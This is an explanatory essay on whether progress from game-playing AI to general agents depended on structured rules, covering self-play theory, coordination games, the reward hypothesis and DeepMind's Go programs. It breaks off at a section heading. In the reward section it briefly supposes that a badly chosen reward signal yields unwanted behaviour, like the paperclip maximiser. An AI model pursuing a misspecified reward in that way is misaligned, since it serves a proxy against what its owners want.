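# From Game-Playing AI to General Agents: Does Progress Depend on Structured Rules?

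## What counts as structured rules, and the road from board games to agents

Games are among the oldest testing grounds of artificial intelligence (AI). Programs that learned by trial and error have matched or beaten the best human players at backgammon, chess, Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II. All of them practised in settings with exact rules, a clear winner and as many rematches as their makers could pay for. The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 write software, operate web pages and carry out office work. Handling a customer's complaint, for example, has no exact rules and no clear winner. Did these agents need the earlier work on games, or did that work merely help, or even delay the field by some years?

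The people who built both kinds of system disagree about how much the work on games helps. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, expects AlphaGo's search and planning techniques to be critical for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, takes nearly the opposite view. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the years of training agents on games were "a misstep". David Silver led the AlphaGo team. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, concede that agents from the game era never made the jump from simulation to reality, but they still want the field to return to learning by trial and error. Silver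 now has a company, Ineffable Intelligence, for that purpose. Investors valued it at $5 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), though their backing doesn't show that the idea is right.

### The vocabulary

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and reacts to what follows from them. A chess program qualifies; a program that labels one photograph and stops does not. "General" is harder to pin down. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, start from a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

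Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, V is the total reward it can expect in one environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments, which have a smaller K, get more weight. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula can't be used as a practical test. It still shows the limits of mastering one game, because a perfect Go program gets the maximum reward in one term of an infinite sum and may get almost none in the rest.

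Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to higher reward become more likely. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, describes the simplest version in *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, an interview on the site of the investor Sequoia Capital. After each game, training makes every move by the winner a little more probable and every move by the loser a little less. This method is crude because it penalizes even a brilliant move in a lost game, and such errors average out only over a great many games.

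In self-play, a system plays against, or with, copies of itself. A beginner playing against its copy wins about half the time because the two are equally skilled and improve at the same pace. If it played a grandmaster instead, it would lose every game and could hardly tell one mistake from another.

Chess is a zero-sum game because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The sale of a second-hand bicycle is non-zero-sum because buyer and seller can both benefit. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook with a preface from 2020, classifies poker and StarCraft as non-zero-sum, perhaps because several players can collude. But both games are zero-sum when played one-on-one, which is how AI had its first big successes in them.

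Tree search means looking ahead by trying out moves and replies in a model of the game before acting. Suppose a player can choose move A or move B. After A, the opponent has one reply that leaves the player a 90% chance of winning and another that leaves 20%. After B, the replies leave 60% and 50%. A competent opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth 20% and B is worth 50%. B is therefore the better move, even though A could lead to the best result. The number of branches makes this kind of search difficult. According to Plaat, a typical chess position offers about 35 moves and a Go position about 250, so looking four moves ahead involves roughly 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. AlphaGo reduced the search by using one neural network to propose a few promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning. But any such search needs a way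 to determine immediately and correctly what happens after each move.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. Given "water boils at 100 degrees", for example, it learns to expect "Celsius". Patel says Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to Karpathy, a model gains two separate things from prediction on this scale, knowledge and general routines for solving problems. The classic board-game programs had no such pretraining.

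### Five features that travel together

"Structured rules" is a loose phrase, and an argument about it goes nowhere if one person has the rulebook in mind and the other the scoreboard. It bundles together five features:

- Fixed rules: exact, unchanging laws of how actions change the situation, which a computer can run as a program (a simulator).
- Automatic score: a program, not a person's judgement, decides how well the agent did.
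- Cheap repetition: the agent can reset the situation and replay it millions of times at little cost.
- Closed set of moves: somebody has listed in advance everything the agent may do or see.
- Matched opponent: an adversary of about equal strength, usually a copy of the agent itself.

Several of these features are among the eleven reasons Schaul and colleagues gave for testing AI on games. The rules of Go fit in a few lines, and a game's score is a ready-made reward. Games can also run fast: Schaul and colleagues cite a version of Super Mario Bros that ran a couple of hundred games per second, and say board games could run at millions per second. They also praise games for a long, smooth learning curve, where beginners can make some progress and experts still have room to improve. A matched opponent provides such a curve automatically. Plaat contrasts games, where the rules define a closed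 set of moves and how the game ends, with preparing a meal or falling in love.

Outside games, a task can have some of these features without the others. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, worked with a program that checks proofs, so it had fixed rules and an automatic verdict but no opponent. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by itself. An explanation that credits "structure" with that result should specify which part of the structure was responsible.

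The grades below are judgement calls.

| Activity | Fixed rules | Automatic score | Cheap repetition | Closed set of moves | Matched opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| StarCraft | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Programming with tests | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
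| Web browsing | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Running a small business | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

In two-player poker, a copy of the program is a suitable opponent for it. At a table of six there is no single adversary, and two players can profit from the weakness of a third. Plaat calls the choice of bets practically continuous, but the possible bets can still be listed. StarCraft is a more extreme case. Plaat cites estimates of between 10^50 and 10^200 possible actions in a position, but the game still defines every action a player can take. StarCraft drops a grade on repetition because simulating a whole battlefield for every game takes far more computation than updating a Go board.

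Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time. The rules specify exactly how armies can move, but players can say anything when they negotiate. Any of a program's six rivals could also be an ally, so the program has to win people over. Copies of the program can play far more games against each other than people can play with it.

Programming with tests is similar to the games. A computer executes code by exact rules and can start again from a clean copy. The tests give an automatic score, but they cover only the cases their writer thought of, so a program can pass them all and still do the wrong thing. Code uses a finite alphabet, but a program can be any length and can call other software that nobody listed beforehand. There is no opponent unless someone sets up one model to write problems for another.

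Websites change without notice, so no simulator can match the live web exactly. A program can check whether some tasks succeeded, such as making a booking, but many tasks have no such check. An engineer can reset a recorded copy of a shop but not a real purchase. The keyboard and mouse allow a short list of actions, but there is no list of everything that may appear on the screen.

A small business has profit, which resembles a score, and Silver and Sutton include profit and sales among the signals that could serve as rewards. But profit arrives late, depends on luck as well as skill, and omits things the owner cares about, such as staying within the law. An agent running the business can't replay the same year, and its competitors aren't matched to its strength. A good deal also leaves both the shop and the customer better off.

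So there is no sharp border between games and work, and engineers can move an activity up the table by adding structure, such as by freezing a website or writing a program that grades invoices. Silver and Sutton sketch a more ambitious but untested version for open-ended goals: a neural network would turn "improve my fitness" into a score built from heart rate, sleep and steps, and would adjust the formula when the user was dissatisfied. But the added structure may leave out whatever made the task hard. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington raised this concern in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), contrasting Go's defined rules with the unpredictable pedestrians and ambiguous shadows of a busy street.

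### Four claims that the debate runs together

The question of whether progress depended on structured rules combines at least four claims. People switch between them mid-argument, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

If structure is necessary, nobody will build a capable general agent without putting it, at some stage, through settings with at least some of the five features. A capable general agent built using only human text and human judgement would disprove this. Supporting evidence has to be less direct, coming from experiments in which researchers remove one feature, keep the rest and see the ability disappear. Silver and Sutton make a similar claim about superhuman ability. They argue that imitation can reach a competent level, but a human rater cannot reward a better idea that the rater fails to appreciate. However, they think much less structure is necessary than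 a board game provides. They want rewards that come from the consequences of an action, and a person's report that a cake tasted good would count, even though it isn't an automatic score.

The claim that structured rules are necessary for progress is informative only if it is limited to settings in which an agent acts. Next-word prediction also has an automatic score and a closed vocabulary, so counting pretraining as structured would make the claim true by definition. Hassabis, by contrast, is talking about techniques that came out of games, so he could be right about search and planning even if no future agent trains on a game.

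A much stronger claim is that structure is sufficient, so that an agent trained hard enough in rule-bound worlds will develop general ability. Silver and Sutton relay, with some caution, the argument that even a simple goal in a complex environment may require a wide variety of skills. Their footnote on this "reward is enough" hypothesis allows the environment to include people and their feedback, so the hypothesis does not imply that closed games are enough. An agent that had only ever played games but could do a company's accounts would be strong evidence for the claim. Agents that kept getting stronger at their game but no better at anything else would be evidence against it, and Silver and Sutton themselves describe the game era in roughly those terms.

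One newer result bears on sufficiency. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes two small models that started from nothing. One wrote short programs that produce sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict the sequences. The predictor then got better at predicting text, music and DNA that it had never seen in training. The developers stress that the method cannot teach a system facts about a reality it has no contact with. If this holds for larger models, closed worlds might supply some general skill, but the knowledge would have to come from elsewhere. The result also covers only prediction, so it remains open whether the skill would carry over to agents, which have to act.

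A third view is that structure was useful but replaceable, and Antonoglou comes close to it. He points out that researchers developed PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on simulated robots and Atari games, and that OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT from human ratings. MuZero, a descendant of AlphaGo that relies on tree search, has helped to compress YouTube videos. But he also calls games limiting, because the real world is messy and unbounded. These cases support the claim that structure was useful, but to show that it was replaceable, someone would have to achieve the same results another way. There is also reason to be cautious about transfer from games. Schaul and colleagues recall that researchers once expected the techniques behind strong chess programs to carry over to real-world problems, and their verdict is "well, no".

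Karpathy argues that games misled research. He wanted something like an accountant, and he "just didn't see how games add up to it". His criticism would be stronger if a neglected approach could have worked years earlier, and weaker if agents turned out to depend on something that only the work on games produced. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, the realistic setting he preferred. It also failed, because an agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. He now says it lacked an underlying language model, so his complaint is as much about the order of the steps as about games. Nobody can test whether a different approach would have worked sooner. Games may have been both useful and misleading, if they produced the right algorithms but held the field's attention for too long.

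### From checkers to office work

Silver and Sutton sketch a curve of how much of the field's effort went into reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes a peak around AlphaZero, a dip, and a return with AlphaProof. The curve isn't based on measurements, and it begins only in 2014. The longer history runs as follows.

- 1959: Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he had begun ten years earlier, adjusted its own way of scoring positions. It was among the first successful programs that learned.
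- 1992: TD-Gammon, by Gerald Tesauro, added a neural network that learned backgammon from self-play. With some hand-made features and a little search it reached world-class level.
- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½. Its contribution was brute search, at 200 million positions per second.
- 2013: DeepMind's Atari player learned video games from the pixels on the screen, with no hand-made description of what they showed.
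- 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 by joining neural networks, self-play and tree search. A year later Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, which did without human games.
- 2019: DeepMind's AlphaStar took self-play into StarCraft II, and OpenAI's program did the same in the team game Dota 2. Both had to act in real time with much of the map out of sight.
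- 2020: GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, brought breadth. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* gives it as the start of what Silver and Sutton call the era of human data.
- 2024 and 2025: Reinforcement learning came back, now on top of language models. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason by rewarding it for solving problems rather than showing it how.
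- Late 2024 onwards: Prototype agents began to operate computers through the same screen, keyboard and mouse that people use. By October 2025 Karpathy was using the coding agents Claude and Codex every day.
- 2026: Hassabis wrote in March that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general model, use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

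## What theory promises for self-play, and where the promise ends

TD-Gammon, AlphaZero and AlphaStar all learned, at least in part, by playing against themselves. This approach could fail, because a player that only meets its own copy might pick up habits that a stranger would punish but the copy never does. For one class of games, which includes chess, Go and two-player poker, there is a proof that a safe way to play exists, and self-play can find it. Most of the work that people now give to AI agents falls outside that class.

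### A strategy that cannot lose on average

The proof goes back to John von Neumann, who published the minimax theorem in 1928. It covers two-player zero-sum games that are finite, which means that each player has a limited number of strategies. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, x the probabilities with which the first player chooses among strategies, and y the same for the second player. Then

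max over x of [min over y of xᵀAy] = min over y of [max over x of xᵀAy] = v

On the left, the first player reveals a mix of strategies and the second picks the reply that is worst for the first player. On the right, the second player reveals first. Revealing first is a disadvantage if players must commit to a single move, since a player who announces "rock" will face paper. Von Neumann showed that this disadvantage disappears when players can choose at random. Both sides equal the same number v, the value of the game, and a mix that guarantees it is an equilibrium strategy.

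In a balanced game, where both players have the same options and the same payoffs, v must be zero. If the first player could secure an average of 0.1, the second could secure 0.1 with the same strategy, and the payoffs would add up to at least 0.2 instead of zero. So an equilibrium player in a balanced game averages zero or better against any opponent, even one who knows the probabilities it uses but not which move it will randomly pick next. Chess is balanced in this sense if the players draw lots for White. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, attribute the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker to this guarantee. They add that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

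A game may have several equilibria, but in the zero-sum case it doesn't matter which one a player has learned. If I play my strategy from one equilibrium and you play yours from another, mine guarantees me at least v and yours limits me to at most v, so I get exactly v.

The guarantee does not mean that the equilibrium strategy does best against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. The guarantee also holds only for the exact equilibrium, which a neural network trained by self-play approximates. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) cites experiments in which purpose-built adversaries beat superhuman Go programs.

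### Rock, paper, scissors

Some forms of self-play never reach a safe strategy, even when one exists. Suppose two copies of a system play rock-paper-scissors, and each plays the best reply to the other's last move. If both start with rock, both switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and the cycle repeats forever. Each new version beats the one before it, so a chart of those results would show steady progress even though the system is no better than when it started. An outsider who spots the pattern wins every round.

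The cure is to reply to the whole record instead of the last move, a procedure that game theorists call fictitious play. After one rock, the best reply is paper. After one rock and one paper, it is still paper, which beats the rock and draws with the paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors would do equally well. If the system always breaks such a tie by switching, it now plays scissors three times, then rock three times, then paper three times, and carries on in runs of three. The totals even out:

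| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most that this mix can lose per round, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1/9 of a point |
| 90 | 31 | 29 | 30 | 1/90 |
| 900 | 301 | 299 | 300 | 1/900 |

Each move's share approaches one third, which is the equilibrium. But only the average approaches equilibrium. The latest move is still part of a predictable run of three, so a player who wants the equilibrium's protection has to draw moves at random from the whole record.

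Bakhtin and colleagues use a smoother variant of this procedure, called hedge. It gives each move a probability proportional to exp(Q/κ), where Q is the average score the move would have earned so far and κ is a "temperature" that falls over time. After the opponent plays rock once, rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −1. With κ at 1, hedge then plays paper 67% of the time, rock 24% and scissors 9%. Again, it is the average over all rounds that settles down.

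Several of the five features matter here. The theorem requires fixed rules and a closed set of moves, and the averaging requires games that are easy to repeat many times. Most importantly, both require an opponent whose gain is exactly the player's loss.

### Two good conventions and no way to choose

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and score 1. If they choose differently, they block each other and score 0.

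Self-play solves this quickly. A few lucky passes on the left make left a little more probable, the copy changes in the same way, and soon both always keep left. Another team runs the same training from a different random start and gets cars that keep right. Each system scores 1 with its own copy, but the two systems score 0 with each other. If many teams do this and each settles on a side at random, half of the pairings agree, so the average score between strangers is 0.5.

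If a car keeps left with probability p and its partner is equally likely to follow either convention, its expected score is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so more computing power can't raise it. Both conventions are equilibria, since neither driver gains by switching alone, but two drivers who follow different conventions score 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, strategies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired.

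*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies a coordination game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and earn 1 point if they choose the same one, so they average 0.1 by guessing. The researchers then reduced the value of one lever to 0.9. Guessing among the other nine now yields an average of 0.11, but two players who both notice that only the worse lever stands out can choose it and earn 0.9 every time. Self-play doesn't choose that lever, because a system playing with its own copy can always get the full point. In the experiment, self-play systems scored 1.0 in training but failed completely with partners from other training runs.

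Their alternative, other-play, trains a system with a copy of itself and randomly relabels the copy's equivalent moves, so that arbitrary conventions no longer help. Systems trained this way chose the 0.9 lever and scored just as well with partners they hadn't trained with. But the designers have to know in advance which moves are equivalent, and both teams have to adopt the method. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that the original argument for other-play's optimality was informal. Other-play also can't score above 0.5 on the narrow road, where neither side stands out.

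Adding a third player can remove the guarantee even when the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them 1 point each. If everyone tosses a fair coin, everyone averages zero and nobody gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players secretly share one coin, their choices always match, and the third player differs half the time and loses an average of 1 point per round, whatever strategy they use. This happens even though the rules are fixed, the scoring is automatic and the game is balanced, because the equilibrium protects a player only against opponents who act separately.

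When a system's partners are people, the conventions it needs come from outside the game. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case. A system that learned from scratch to cooperate through free conversation would almost certainly not arrive at English, so it would do badly with an English speaker even after unlimited training. They also report that an earlier Diplomacy program that learned without data from human games was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself.

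*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game to test whether language models have learned the missing conventions from human text. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a light without losing points. Bob sees only the light, and the pair gain 10 points if he guesses the animal and lose 10 if he doesn't. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a net 5. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are each worth 10 to partners who share the convention, but strangers who guess average zero, so removing the wall is the sensible choice for them.

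The strongest models often didn't remove the wall. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, which worked when it played with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 read the same light as a dog, and in its written reasoning it called that reading the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did remove the wall. Newer models didn't improve steadily either, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. When the researchers gave the models a shared page of general principles for coordination, they consistently took the safe 5 points. Each pairing played only ten rounds, and Hayler and colleagues regard success in such games as necessary for real coordination but not sufficient. Still, human text alone evidently didn't give the models a common convention here, and an agreement made outside the game helped.

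Self-play can still work where the theorem doesn't apply. It produced very strong play in six-player poker, for example. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) found that self-play improved a language model's bargaining in cooperative and mixed games but hardly at all in the strictly competitive one, the reverse of what the theory would suggest.

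### Is reward enough?

The minimax theorem concerns one game at a time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a far broader hypothesis, that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving a single goal, the maximisation of reward. The paper's example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To succeed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels that might steal the nuts. It needs no separate goal for memory or social skill. Silver and Sutton later took up this hypothesis in their essay on experience.

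The argument has two parts, and the first is much stronger than the second. The first is close to true by definition: if doing well in an environment requires an ability, then optimal behaviour there must include that ability. The second is a conjecture that a good enough learner will acquire those abilities by trial and error in a rich enough environment, and so become generally intelligent. The evidence for this conjecture comes mostly from games. AlphaZero's reward was zero until the end of each game and then +1 or −1, yet it learned openings, attack, defence and the balance between influence and territory, which earlier Go programmers had often treated as separate problems.

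Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience the learner would need, and they accept that one could build artificial environments in which learning fails. Sutton was blunter in AIhub's 2021 interview *What is AI?*, saying, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." On that reading, reward specifies what a general agent should achieve but not how to build one. The claim that reward is enough is a thought experiment, as a McGill University course presents it, not a theorem.

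A reply in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticizes the claim as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and repeatedly asserted without specific evidence. This seems fair to the conjecture as it stands. If a learner in some rich world stopped improving, a defender could always answer that the world wasn't rich enough or the learner wasn't good enough.

A related objection is that the argument moves the difficulty into the environment. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles on an empty grid will learn to walk to them. Silver and colleagues imagine the same reward in a world like ours, where the agent might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. Since the reward is the same, what makes the second agent intelligent must come from its environment. Somebody still has to supply that environment, including everything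 that was hard to program in the first place.

Their best answer is that the world already exists and its details matter little, so the designer needn't craft a special environment or find the one right reward. They argue that human brains develop sophisticated abilities in any culture, and that many different rewards in many different habitats would demand perception, movement and planning. I find this persuasive as an account of what a rich world demands, but much less so as a case for learning from scratch, because a baby's brain starts with the results of a very long evolution. They acknowledge that evolution may explain that starting point.

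The answer relies on a rich world that is not a closed game. Even if the hypothesis is true, then, it gives hardly any reason to think that agents need closed games or structured rules.

Unlike the game theorists, Silver and colleagues would have an agent treat all other agents as part of its environment and simply maximise reward. This can beat an equilibrium strategy because it exploits other players' mistakes. It also always has a single best achievable value, whereas different equilibria can have different values. But in the narrow-road example, the best achievable value with an unknown partner is 0.5. To do better, the agent needs experience with the partners it will actually meet, which is hard to get when those partners are people, because they can't replay a conversation a million times.

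In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the idea that a reward can be one number. They note that Go has a single clear objective, but an agent in a less restricted setting has to weigh several. Suppose a delivery robot can follow a hasty routine that scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, a cautious one that scores 0 and 10, or a mixed one that scores 4 and 4. If the two scores are combined using weights that sum to one, the mixed routine always gets 4 and the better of the other two gets at least 5. So no weighting selects the mixed routine, even if the robot's owner would much prefer it.

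However, that is a flaw of weighted sums, and some other single-number rewards avoid it. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would be highest for the mixed routine. If care and speed both vary continuously, no single number can express a strict ranking in which any gain in care, however small, outranks every gain in speed. With a finite list of options, a large enough weight on care gives the same ranking, so I doubt this matters much in practice.

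Changing goals are probably the better objection. If an agent's owner starts to care more about energy use than about speed, an agent that received the two scores separately can re-weigh what it knows, while one that has only seen their total has no basis for adjusting. Separate scores also affect the first half of this section, because the guarantee that a finite game has an equilibrium assumes one score per player. Vamplew and colleagues cite a proof that games with several scores per player may have none.

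Defenders can reply that an agent with a single reward may develop several goals of its own. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues concede that this could happen in a machine, but they think it more practical to design the separate goals directly. Even if the defenders are right, they add, a sufficient reward may exist without anyone knowing how to build it. An engineer who describes a squirrel as maximising "survival" still doesn't know what signal to send to a robot. A badly chosen signal can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. The pebble collector that founds a company resembles the machine in a well-known thought experiment that turns the whole world into paperclips.

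### When the rules change without notice

So far the rules have been fixed, even when partners and goals were uncertain. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of situations, a set of actions, fixed probabilities for what each action leads to, and a reward. The agent looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward under those probabilities. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) object in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that this setup assumes away much of what makes the real world hard.

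They build on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Risk is measurable uncertainty, like the roll of a die. Knightian uncertainty covers events to which nobody can assign a probability, often because nobody has thought of them. Before the wheel existed, for instance, nobody could have estimated the chance of its invention, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it.

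Samothrakis and colleagues turn this into a test for games. They define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one whose rules, rewards, possible moves and observations can change abruptly at any point. In their example, a chess rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop or a king. Everything a program has learned about good positions may now be wrong, and it can't look ahead because it has no model of the new game. They add that giving a program a perfect model in advance already solves a large part of the problem, so success at ordinary chess would be weak evidence of general ability.

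Suppose an agent can follow either a finely tuned routine, which scores 10 under the current rules and −20 if they change, or a more careful one, which scores 8 either way. If the chance of a change is p, the tuned routine scores 10 − 30p on average, so it is better when p is below 1 in 15. An agent trained where the rules never change has seen p = 0 and will always choose the tuned routine. Lehman and colleagues suspect that hard optimisation makes this worse, because it rewards an agent for relying on every regularity of its training world. Their example from finance is the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders optimised against models in which large numbers of risky loans could not fail together.

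The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. He argued that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On that view, the agent should estimate p and carry on. This works when the event is among the possibilities the agent has listed. The objection is that the troublesome events are the ones nobody listed, and a method that spreads all its probability over known possibilities leaves none for them.

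A defender of reinforcement learning has a stronger reply, which is that an agent that keeps learning could adapt after the rook changes. Silver and colleagues explicitly include changing environments in their hypothesis. Lehman and colleagues grant that some extensions, such as training systems to learn new tasks quickly, answer their criticism in theory, but they doubt that these do so in practice. The main question seems to be whether practice with many kinds of change prepares an agent for a kind it has never met, and it has to be answered by experiment.

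The evidence from Samothrakis and colleagues is mixed. They point out that a driving system trained only in the United States would probably fail in Britain, while human drivers manage the switch with some discomfort. They also cite zebra mussels, which reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived, but this example is biased because we hear about the species that survived the trip and not the ones that died on arrival. They relied partly on language models' failures at tasks as simple as addition, a criticism from 2024 that is now much weaker. Their logical point doesn't depend on those failures. A policy can be optimal under one set of rules and worth little under another, and we can't work out how much worse it will do from a proof about the first set.

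Optimisation is still useful. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) sensibly proposes using it for problems with a clear objective, and using an open-ended search for novelty to find objectives that nobody had written down.

### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

The results on self-play all have the form "if the game meets these conditions, this procedure works", so they can't show that the conditions or the procedure are necessary. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, self-play isn't necessary because a student can work out the equilibrium on paper. To prove that general agents need structured rules, someone would have to show that every method without them fails, and neither the minimax theorem nor the reward hypothesis comes close to showing that.

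The narrow-road result is the closest thing here to a proof of necessity, and it suggests a need for information from outside the game. No amount of self-play raises a driver's score with strangers above 0.5. To do better, the driver needs to know which side people actually use, which the rules don't specify.

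## Removing human examples and given rules: from AlphaGo to MuZero

An ablation is an experiment that tests what an agent needs by removing one thing and measuring how much worse the agent performs. DeepMind's Go programs come close to a series of ablations, because each new version between 2016 and 2019 worked without something its predecessor had relied on.

| Program | What it did without | What it kept | Result |
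|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games | The rules, tree search, design specific to Go | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Design specific to Go | The rules, tree search | Beat a version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, when looking ahead | Tree search, a real game to practise in | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go |

DeepMind usually changed several parts of the program at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of each removal. But playing strength never fell, which would be surprising if the removed parts were essential.

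### Without human games

AlphaGo first learned to imitate people by studying millions of positions from tens of thousands of human games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, by Hassabis's estimate. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. It was given the rules, made its first moves at random and learned from the results. It won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

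The lack of human games can't explain all of that score, because AlphaGo Zero also dropped the hand-made board descriptions that AlphaGo had used. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) quotes a fairer comparison from the AlphaGo Zero paper, in which learning from scratch took just a few hours longer than learning from expert games and led to much stronger play.

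Human examples, however, are not one of the five features of structure. Go has all five, and AlphaGo Zero kept them. Its success shows that the five together can replace human examples in Go, but not that an agent can do without any one of them.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search, and each improves the other:

1. The network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, written p, and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).
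2. The search runs 800 simulations from that position, each following one line of play. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
3. AlphaZero picks its move according to π and does the same for the other side until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
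4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. The next games use the adjusted network.

Training does this by reducing a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third discourages extreme values of θ, which stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and c is a constant.

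Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.4 and gives three possible moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search runs 640 of its 800 simulations on the second move and 80 on each of the others, so π is 10%, 80% and 10%. The player then wins the game. The first term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, and the second is 1.19. If the network's probabilities had equalled π, the second term would have been 0.64, the lowest possible for this π.

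The search gives better move probabilities than the network alone because it checks where the moves the network rates highest lead. Once the network has learned to predict the search's choices, the next search starts from better guesses and can improve on them again. Training also needs the real result z, because otherwise the network would learn only from its own estimates.

Older chess programs assume the opponent's best reply at every branch, while AlphaZero averages the values it finds. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks, which make occasional large errors. These errors tend to cancel in an average, whereas a search for the single best line tends to pick out the largest one.

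### Without design specific to Go

A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples. This would fail in chess, where pawns move only forwards. AlphaZero omits this step and uses the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), apart from the amount of random noise that makes it try unusual moves. It also keeps training a single network instead of testing each new network against the previous best one, as AlphaGo Zero did.

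Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The chess copy played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, or about 1,360 per second. It used 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it then won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. The two sides ran on different kinds of hardware, so it's hard to say how equal the matches were. But AlphaZero didn't beat Stockfish by searching more, since it examined only 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

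AlphaZero won 60–40 at Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, which suggests that the features specific to Go weren't essential. The match doesn't prove that AlphaZero was the strongest Go program, because DeepMind had trained another version of AlphaGo Zero for far longer.

### Without the rules in the look-ahead

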